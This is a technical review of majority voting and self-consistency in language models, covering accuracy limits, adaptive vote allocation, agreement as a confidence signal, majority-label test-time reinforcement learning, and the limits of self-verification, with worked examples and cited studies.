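*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves this result. It defines $p_i(a)$ as the total probability of all reasoning chains that end in $a$, which also helps explain why voting usually beats a single greedy answer. Suppose the most likely chain has a probability of 5% and is the only one that reaches a certain wrong answer, while 20 chains with a probability of 2% each reach the right one. The right answer has a total probability of 40% and wins a large vote, although each of its chains is less likely than the wrong one. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, so it cannot add up probabilities this way.

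Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" because it makes the model's most likely answer nearly certain to win. They show that the chance of any other answer winning shrinks exponentially with more votes, whether the most likely answer is right or wrong. More votes therefore make a correct result less likely when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

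### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a test has three groups of questions:

- On 60 questions, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.9.
- On 20 questions, the correct answer has probability 0.4 and the errors scatter, so that no two wrong samples agree.
- On the last 20, the correct answer has probability 0.3, one particular wrong answer has probability 0.5, and the remaining errors scatter.

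A single sample is right on $60 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.4 + 20 \times 0.3 = 68$ questions on average. The most likely answer is correct in the first two groups, so the voting limit is 80%. The table shows the expected number of correct answers for different numbers of votes, assuming that errors in the first group also scatter and that ties are broken at random.

| Votes | First 60 | Next 20 | Last 20 | Total | pass@k |
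|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 19.2 | 4.7 | 83.9 | 99.3 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 83.1 | 100.0 |
| 50 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 1.1 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 80.2 | 100.0 |
| Unlimited | 60.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

Accuracy peaks at about 84% with 11 or 12 votes and then falls back to 80%. Small votes do well because they settle most of the questions in the second group, while the correct answer still sometimes wins by luck in the third group. Larger votes remove that luck, and accuracy in the third group drops from 30% to zero. The largest vote is therefore not always the most accurate, and anyone with labelled test questions has reason to check whether a smaller one scores higher.

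Pass@k approaches 100% as the number of samples grows because the correct answer has some chance of appearing on every question. The whole 20-point gap between that limit and majority voting's limit comes from questions where the correct answer is among the samples but the vote selects a different one. A perfect self-check would recover those 20 points.

An imperfect check might also be enough. Wu and colleagues also derived the limit for a vote that weights each sample by a score. In that limit, the answer with the highest product of probability and average score wins. In the last group, the correct answer wins if its solutions score on average more than $0.5/0.3$, or about 1.67, times as high as solutions with the popular wrong answer. Suppose the score is the share of checks that a solution passes. If a checker approves 95% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is 1.58,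 which is slightly too low. If it approves only 50% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.9, which is high enough to raise the limit from 80% to 100%.

This condition is much easier to meet than the one for a single verdict that overrules a vote, because the checker scores every sample and a slight preference for correct solutions adds up. But every sample needs a check, and the ratio has to hold for the popular wrong answer on that question, which the model may score higher than its other mistakes.

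### Why pass@k keeps rising

In the best-known demonstration of this gap, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a separate reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of about one problem.

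When correct answers are rare, drawing more samples raises pass@k but doesn't help the majority vote. If one sample in 1,000 is correct, a set of 100 samples contains a correct one about 10% of the time, and a set of 10,000 almost always does. But the larger set would have only about ten correct samples, and any wrong answer that appears more than ten times would outvote them.

A high pass@k can exaggerate what a check could achieve, because rare correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. To look for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains that had reached the correct answer on GSM8K, and more than 90% followed valid steps. On the hardest problems, where at most 10% of samples were correct, 11 of the 15 chains they read were valid, one was flawed, and three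 belonged to a problem with an error in its answer key. The correct samples on GSM8K were therefore mostly real solutions that a good check could have recognised. They did not do the same inspection for the harder MATH problems, where the gap was widest.

### Correlation does not determine the limit

A common explanation for the plateau is that a model's votes are correlated, so that many votes carry only as much information as a few. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, for example, attribute wrong majorities among AI agents to shared biases that make their errors correlated. A standard formula seems to put a number on this. Score each sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $p$ be a question's chance of a correct sample, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ over all questions. The correlation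 between two samples on the same randomly chosen question is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

The numerator measures how much difficulty varies between questions, and the denominator is the variance of a single score. If every question were equally hard, $\rho$ would be zero. The average of $N$ scores on one such question then varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent scores:

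$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

In the 100-question test, the variance of $p$ is

$$0.6 \times 0.22^2 + 0.2 \times 0.28^2 + 0.2 \times 0.38^2 = 0.0736$$

and $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is $0.68 \times 0.32 = 0.2176$, so $\rho$ is about 0.34. Ten samples then have an effective number of 2.5 and 100 samples have 2.9. However many one draws, the number never exceeds $1/\rho$, or about three.

The effective number of voters, about three here, does not determine how accurate a large vote can be. Three independent voters who are each right 68% of the time reach a correct majority 76% of the time, and it is a coincidence that this is fairly close to the true limit of 80%. If the errors in the last group of questions scattered instead of gathering on one answer, the chance of a correct sample on those questions would still be 0.3, so $\rho$ would still be 0.34 and the effective number would still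 be about three. But the correct answer would then be the most common one on every question, so accuracy would be 96% with ten votes and would approach 100% with more.

Changing the second group has the opposite effect. If its errors all agree, the wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4. With the last group restored to its original form, the limit falls to 60%, and $\rho$ is again unchanged. Voting can fail completely even when the correlation is zero. If the correct answer had probability 0.3 and one wrong answer had probability 0.5 on every question in a test, difficulty would not vary. Every vote would then count in full under the formula, but accuracy would still fall to zero as more votes were added.

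The formula correctly describes how precisely the average score measures a model's overall accuracy. A hundred samples on one question give about as much information about that accuracy as single samples on three different questions, so a benchmark should use many questions. A vote, however, tries to identify the model's most common answer to one question, and every sample adds new evidence about that. Whether the vote ends up right depends on whether the errors gather on one answer.

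The accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether the wrong samples agree with each other, which logs don't show if they record only whether each sample was right. *Which Answers Agree?* gives the example of drawing nine votes from a pool of 20 samples, eight of them correct. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong samples all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

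Average accuracy and correlation do not determine the limit, even on yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers to a question are the same. On these questions, the modal answer is correct exactly when $p$ is above one half. If the 100 questions were all yes-or-no, with the same values of $p$, the limit would be 60%. A different test, with 80 questions at $p$ of about 0.816 and 20 at about 0.137, would have the same average accuracy (68%) and correlation (0.34) but a limit of 80%.

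*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) estimates average accuracy, and the correlation between samples' correctness, by recording whether each of two samples per question is right. These two numbers set upper and lower bounds on accuracy with three votes and with an unlimited number, but they do not determine how accuracy changes with more votes. In the paper's experiments on two yes-or-no language tasks, accuracy with one sample did not predict where repeated sampling would help most.

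### How quickly a vote settles

The number of votes needed on a question depends on how close the contest is between its two most likely answers. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, bound the chance that a vote of $x$ samples misses the modal answer. Leaving out a small term that fades as votes accumulate, the bound is

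$$\Pr(\text{vote misses the modal answer}) \le e^{-mx}, \qquad m = \left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up, and $m$ is the margin. The table shows how many votes bring the bound down to 1%.

| Most likely answer | Runner-up | Margin | Votes for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.025 | about 180 |
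| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.007 | about 640 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.002 | about 2,400 |

Halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The bound is cautious. In the 100-question test, an answer with probability 0.3 had only about a 1% chance of beating one with probability 0.5 after 100 votes. Feng and colleagues compared the bound with real answer distributions from three Llama and Qwen models, using 100 samples per question. The error generally fell 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the bound predicts, and the margin correlated strongly with how fast it fell (0.86 to 1.00).

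Accuracy on a whole benchmark improves slowly after the first few votes, despite the exponential decline on each question, because questions settle at different times. Early votes settle the many questions with a clear favourite, which leaves the close ones. After $x$ votes, the questions still in doubt are roughly those with a margin below $1/x$. Since the margin depends on the square of the gap between the top two answers, these are the questions whose gap is below some multiple of $1/\sqrt{x}$. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, the share of unsettled questions also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{x}$.

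Halving the remaining error therefore takes four times as many votes. If accuracy is 8 points below its limit at 10 votes, it will be about 4 points below at 40, 2 points at 160 and 1 point at 640. Wu and colleagues proved that accuracy on a fixed set of questions approaches its limit exponentially. Both results hold because a finite test has a question with the closest vote, and the exponential decline in error takes over once the winning answer starts to stabilize even on that question. On a large test, this can take an impractical number of votes.

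This calculation covers only questions whose modal answer is correct. On the others, more votes reduce accuracy, which partly offsets the gain. Feng and colleagues found that error fell steadily with more votes on benchmarks with free-form answers, but on multiple-choice benchmarks it often fell and then rose again, as in the 100-question test. They suggest that a short list of options concentrates errors on a few wrong answers, making one of them more likely to be the modal answer.

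The gains from adding votes are already small at modest vote counts. *Which Answers Agree?* calculated the effect of going from 9 to 17 votes on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and for gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose by 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points. Across 3,600 questions, the 28,800 extra samples produced only 7 to 20 more correct answers. On 14 other sets of stored answers, mostly from older models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33.

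### Spending more votes on close questions

Since questions settle at such different speeds, giving each the same number of votes is wasteful. Feng and colleagues worked out the ideal distribution for someone who knows every margin. After $x$ votes on a question with margin $m$, one more vote reduces the expected error by about $m e^{-mx}$. It pays to keep sampling until this gain has fallen to the same threshold $\lambda$ on every question, where a larger budget allows a lower threshold. Solving for $x$ gives

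$$x = \frac{\ln(m/\lambda)}{m} \quad \text{if } m \ge \lambda, \qquad x = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

With a threshold of 0.005, a question with a margin of 0.4 gets 11 votes, one with a margin of 0.1 gets 30, and one with a margin of 0.02 gets 69. At a margin of 0.006 the number drops to 30, and at 0.004 it is zero. The most votes go to questions that are close but can still be settled with a reasonable number of votes. In practice, even the closest questions need one vote, since the system has to return an answer.

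Real systems have to estimate the margins from the votes so far. One method, Adaptive-Consistency, calculates the probability that the runner-up is really the more likely answer. If the top two answers have four votes and three, that probability is 36%, assuming no prior knowledge about which is more likely. If the votes are seven to none, it is 0.4%, and there is little reason to continue. Feng and colleagues combined this probability with a second score that works better at large budgets. Their method, Blend-ASC, always gives the next sample to the question with the least certain result.

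On average, Blend-ASC needed 6.8 times fewer samples than ordinary voting to match the accuracy of 64 votes per question. An allocation fixed in advance from each question's true answer probabilities needed only 4.7 times fewer. Blend-ASC probably did better because a running count shows when the samples drawn so far have already produced a clear winner.

These savings depend on the temperature. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 reduced Blend-ASC's advantage over ordinary voting to a factor of 3.1. The tests also included only questions whose modal answer was correct, so they measured how many samples a method needs to find the modal answer, not how often that answer is right. When the vote is close, no method of this kind can distinguish questions where the correct answer is about to win from those where it is about to lose. If it is about to lose, extra votes cost money and lower accuracy.

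Results on complete benchmarks are more modest but still favourable. Li and Long used Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K to test a rule that stops voting when one answer leads by three votes or after nine votes. It matched the accuracy of a 17-vote majority with 21% of the tokens. A more elaborate method, which estimates each margin from three initial votes and then distributes the rest, did less well. With a target of nine votes per question, it made 42 errors on 659 questions and used slightly fewer votes than a uniform vote, which made 44 errors. With a target of five, its error rate was 8.0%, higher than the uniform vote's 7.0%, because the three initial votes left few to distribute.

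*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) also drew more samples only for questions where the top answer's lead was small. Of 1,000 test questions, 387 were still being sampled at the next recorded stage, then 226, and finally one. The method reached 77.3% accuracy without using the full budget on every question. *PETS* uses a warm-up stage to learn about the questions before it allocates the remaining samples.

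Comparisons of voting and self-verification at fixed compute budgets mostly gave every question the same number of votes, so they overstate how much compute voting needs. If voting can stop early, self-verification would have to perform better to justify its compute at small budgets. But stopping early also means voting reaches the point where more votes stop helping with less compute, which leaves more of the budget for self-verification.

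## How often the majority is wrong, and what agreement shows

A majority vote over many samples is only as accurate as the model's most common answer, which can be wrong more often than right on hard science questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this by having two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times. Bahuguna counted a question as harmed if a 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample.

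| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions harmed by voting | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Accuracy with the better of the two on every question | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| Average loss on a harmed question | 16 points | 15 points |
| Average gain on the other questions | 28 points | 40 points |

Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and registered a prediction that voting would harm at least a third of the other 151. It harmed 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

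### Why accuracy rose when most questions got worse

Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise it overall, if it gains more on the rest than it loses on those. Suppose a model answers six questions correctly 15% of the time, giving one particular wrong answer more often, and answers four others correctly 65% of the time. A large vote settles on the most common answer, so accuracy falls to zero on the first six and rises to 100% on the other four. The expected number of correct answers falls by 0.9 on the six and rises by 1.4 on the four, which raises overall accuracy from 35% to 40%.

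The last two rows of the table show the same pattern in the real data. They are calculated from the row above, which gives the score of someone who knew the answers and could choose between one sample and a vote on each question. For Qwen, that score is 9.3 points higher than always voting, so voting lost the equivalent of about 18 correct answers across the 112 questions it harmed, and gained about 24 across the other 86.

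The count of harmed questions overstates the loss because a fall in accuracy from 2% to zero counts as much as a fall of 47 points, the worst case for Qwen. Average accuracy is a better measure for deciding whether to vote on every question. But the average gain was also uncertain. On the 151 questions held back for the test, Qwen scored 31.8% with or without voting, so its whole gain came from the other 47 questions.

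### Trying to predict which questions to vote on

A method that used little compute to recognise in advance the questions that voting harms could raise accuracy by up to 9 or 10 points. Bahuguna checked whether any of three signals that need no answer key could identify these questions.

Agreement among samples was the most obvious signal for deciding when to take a full vote. The rule drew eight samples, returned their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took the full vote of 64. Its accuracy was within about 0.1 points of always taking the full vote, while using 63% of the samples with Qwen and 71% with Llama. None of 22 variants did meaningfully better. The rule could hardly improve accuracy, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will nearly always return the same answer.

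Agreement was also a poor predictor of whether the majority was right. Qwen's majority answer was correct on 52.5% of the questions where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, and on about 30% of the rest. Llama's was correct on 28.6% of its high-agreement questions and 30.4% of those with less than 50% agreement. Bahuguna treats that reversal as an open problem, but Llama had only 35 high-agreement questions, and one more correct answer among them would have eliminated the reversal.

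Another rule averaged the model's uncertainty about each token over the whole chain. It scored the same as a single sample with Qwen and the same as the full vote with Llama. Only one of the about 600 tokens in a chain was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then measured the model's confidence as it wrote its answer, by comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely one. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds in favor of the chosen letter were typically more than 700 million to one. The reasoning had presumably settled the choice before the model wrote the letter. Across all questions, correct samples had odds above 22,000 to one slightly more often than wrong samples did (82.0% against 76.2%). But choosing between conflicting answers requires comparing samples for the same question, and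 Bahuguna found no detectable difference between those.

Later versions of the paper corrected several claims:

- The first version blamed the failure of both rules on confidence that does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this as a general explanation after finding that the token average hardly measured confidence.
- It also called the benchmark uniformly hard. In fact, Qwen was right at most 5% or at least 95% of the time on 45 questions.
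- The second version reported some success in estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. Bahuguna reran the analysis with 20 random seeds and required each result to hold in 16. The three results held in 8, 14 and 14, so the third version marks them as unsupported.

The count of harmed questions survived these checks. With different random tie-breaking, it ranged from 109 to 113 for Qwen.

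### How closely agreement follows correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited agreement as a measure of confidence on a much larger scale. It used the GPT-4.1 data mentioned earlier, which contains 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course collected the data, drawing 50 samples per question.

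Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was right. It was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but fairly weak, at 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. These figures look slightly worse than they are, because an answer can only be right or wrong. Even a perfect signal would reach only about 0.87 when half the majority answers are right, and less when the split is more uneven.

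GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so keeping only the high-agreement answers lowered it by just four percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36–43% of the time, or 28% when it was prompted to reason step by step.

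Part of this agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, and mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the intervals overlap. Its majority answer had the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions. Both mini and GPT-4.1 also chose D about 15% of the time, whatever option D contained. The answer key may be wrong on a few questions, which would make some correct, confident answers look wrong.

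Ding also compared agreement with two kinds of self-assessment, using mini on 50 GPQA questions. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with the model's stated confidence, and 0.19 with the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true. All three intervals were wide, so this does not show that agreement is better, but it does suggest that a quick self-assessment can't easily replace a vote count. On AIME, where mini was usually wrong, its stated confidence averaged 92% on the three of 50 questions for which Ding could extract a figure.

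A smaller check used three Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions.

| Model | Correlation with correctness | Errors among answers with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 36% |

Opus reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions but answered 58% correctly, while Sonnet answered 63% correctly. Ding sees the same pattern as with GPT-4.1, in which the most consistent model is not the most accurate. The Claude results support this pattern only weakly, because the difference in accuracy is only two or three questions.

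The 48% error rate is a poor estimate for current systems, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is not a reasoning model, and most of the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. The Claude models did reason internally, even when asked for a direct answer.

### Agreement in reasoning models

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first pair of columns shows how often two wrong answers to the same question matched.

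| Benchmark | Matching wrong answers, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Questions with under half the samples right, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 60% | 75% | 21.4% | 15.0% |

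Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which makes them harder to outvote. It also left far fewer questions on which most of the model's answers were wrong. Qwen3-32B showed both effects on all five benchmarks. The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500, where going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Agreement still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones with reasoning on, but slightly less well. Althoubi measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. For Qwen3-8B, turning reasoning on lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks combined. On GPQA-Diamond alone, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 across four reasoning models.

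Lucky guesses limit any such signal on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model with accuracy $a$ knows some answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. It then knows a fraction $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. Since nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

In Bahuguna's study, Llama-3-8B had 27.3% accuracy on four-option questions, which puts this limit at about 0.56. That may be enough to explain why its agreement was uninformative. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the limit on GPQA is 0.90, well above the 0.74 it scored, so guessing does not explain most of its shortfall.

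Althoubi also tried weighting votes by other signs of confidence, such as token probabilities and the length of the reasoning chain. None of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Agreement looks much more useful when a model is usually right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They mostly varied the question, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering its options, so their consistency score is not quite the same as agreement among repeated samples. About 90% of answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and only 5.8% of those were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Because the consistent answers were so numerous, they still accounted for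 60% of the errors.

Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would have removed few additional errors, because most of the consistent wrong answers were the same in every version of the question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* also found that agreement tracked correctness, across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

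### Voting only when it helps

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models small enough to run on a phone, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. On 200 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, they compared one greedy answer with a majority vote over five answers. They counted a question as harmed only when the greedy answer was right and the vote was wrong. This definition is stricter than Bahuguna's, which includes any fall in the chance of being right.

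Voting hurt results on 3–10.5% of the questions and helped on 4–12.5%. It raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark. The exception was the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

Yang and colleagues then considered an ideal rule that uses the vote only when it corrects a wrong greedy answer:

$$\text{always voting} = \text{greedy} + \text{helped} - \text{harmed}$$
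$$\text{ideal rule} = \text{greedy} + \text{helped}$$

An ideal rule, which would use voting only on questions where it helps, beats always voting by exactly the share of questions that voting harms. For the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, voting helped on 4% of questions and harmed 7%, so the ideal rule would score 16.5%, 7 points more than always voting. In every test, the rule beat always voting with less than a third of the computation.

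All of that gain in accuracy depends on using an answer key to pick the right one of the two answers. Some of the gain also comes from having two chances. If two independent attempts are each right 30% of the time, at least one of them is right 51% of the time, even if neither method is better.

Without the answer key, Yang and colleagues decided when to vote using the model's token probabilities on the greedy answer and, in most cases, simple features of the question. Compared with always voting, their rule used 36–79% less computation and kept 98–99% of the accuracy. The 98–99% is uncertain because the intervals extend down to 76–86%, and because Yang and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same questions they used to test it.

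In 80–90% of the harmed cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Sampling more answers might have reversed some of these results, but the study tested only five-answer votes.

### Majority answers as training labels

A wrong majority answer can do lasting damage if it becomes a training label. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions that come without answers. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each chain that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other chain earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded chains more likely, even if their answer is wrong, and the process repeats.

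He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does on a single question. If the majority answer has probability $p$, an update that fully optimises the reward changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates. If that answer is wrong and the right one starts at 30%, the right one falls to about 3%. Real updates go only part of the way. But He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model will eventually give that answer every time.

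The training therefore teaches the model to give its most common answer every time. Training separately on each question in the earlier 100-question example would raise the accuracy of a single answer from 68% to 80%, the limit for voting. On the 20 questions where the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples would no longer turn up the right one. In practice, training on one question also changes the answers to others, so the overall result can be better or worse than this.

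He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it for agreement among its own answers. At first it did as well on three competition benchmarks as a model trained with the answer key. Later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rising agreement therefore does not show that such training is working.

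Short runs on small sets of questions often help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. By their figures, TTRL raised the average accuracy of single answers in 23 cases, lowered it in four, all on multiple-choice questions, and collapsed in three. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro.

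Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes more cautious updates when agreement is low, because the sample may then have missed the model's most common answer. The method does not help when nearly all the sampled answers are the same wrong answer.

Other reports describe when such training is riskiest. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority labels rises sharply with question difficulty, so the labels are worst on the questions where a model has the most to learn. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) links collapse to larger training sets, which is consistent with the better results on small ones. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates how labels can also get worse during training.

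He and colleagues report early evidence that rewards based on self-verification can keep improving a model without this collapse. They expect this to happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

### Testing agreement in a new domain

Agreement is a usable sign of correctness in a new domain if high-agreement answers are wrong rarely enough for the intended use. Checking this requires a sample of questions with known answers, which Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting before relying on consistency in a new field. The main figures to measure are the error rate above the chosen agreement threshold, the error rate of all answers, and the share of questions that clear the threshold. GPT-4.1 on GPQA would fail such a test, since its error rate was 48% above the threshold and 52% overall. The finance models would pass if an error rate of about 6% were acceptable.

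A fairly small sample can rule out a high error rate. If 60 high-agreement answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. Measuring a rate of about 6% to within two percentage points takes roughly 540 high-agreement answers. An expert should also review the high-agreement answers marked wrong, since some may be mistakes in the answer key.

The test should use the same model, prompt and number of samples as the final system, because thresholds transfer poorly. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence signals on Gemma-3 models and applied it to Olmo-3 models. Its accuracy predictions were off by an average of 34 points, compared with 10 points when it was fitted on Olmo-3. With multiple-choice questions, it also helps to shuffle the options between samples and count agreement on their content, so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for confidence.

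Developers who use majority answers as training labels would need to measure accuracy throughout training, not only at the start. They would need to hold out some labelled questions for this and stop training when accuracy on them falls, even if agreement is still rising.

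## Whether a model's checks fail where its votes fail

A self-check can correct a wrong majority only if the model can detect, when checking, a mistake that it usually makes when solving. Some researchers doubt that this happens often. They think votes and self-checks rely on the same knowledge, so a gap in that knowledge makes both fail, and only information from outside the model can raise accuracy above the limit of voting.

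### The case for outside checks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argued for outside checks after experiments with GPT-4. They chose tasks where a short program can check whether a solution is valid. These included the Game of 24 and graph colouring, in which the model assigns a colour to each point in a network so that no two connected points match. They also used Blocksworld, in which the model plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with the names disguised.

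In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a program judged the attempts. It either reported the first error in each attempt to GPT-4, or gave no feedback and picked out a valid solution from up to 15 independent attempts. The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved.

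| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Vote of 15 | Program picks from 15 | Program names first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 28 | 38 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 14 | 40 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 42 | 68 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

Self-critique did worse than a single answer on three of the four tasks, and voting hardly changed the score. Yet GPT-4 could often produce a valid solution, since the program found one among its answers for 40 of the 100 graphs. Stechly and colleagues conclude that a language model should propose solutions and an outside program should judge them.

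They also reject the usual argument for self-checking, that checking is easier than solving. Checking is easier for an algorithm, which can check a colouring by looking at each connection once, but it need not be easier for a language model if, as they suspect, the model works more by retrieval than by following a procedure. GPT-4's criticisms of colourings often cited connections that did not exist.

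### Replies from later planning experiments

The experiment is weak evidence about voting in general, because correct votes could split among many valid solutions, as with SAT puzzles. Renaming the colours in a four-colour solution gives 24 versions of the same colouring, which an exact-match vote counts as different answers.

On graph colouring, GPT-4 as a checker rejected 95.8% of valid solutions and 93.5% of invalid ones. If it had been blind to the errors it made as a solver, it would have approved the invalid solutions, so its errors as a checker also don't look much like shared mistakes. An earlier Blocksworld study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), fits the idea of shared mistakes better. The model solved 55 of 100 problems with self-critique and 88 with an outside verifier, and the paper attributes the gap largely to wrong plans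 that the model had approved.

Later models did much better at this kind of task. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), self-critique without an outside verifier raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. Gemma-2 27B did not improve.

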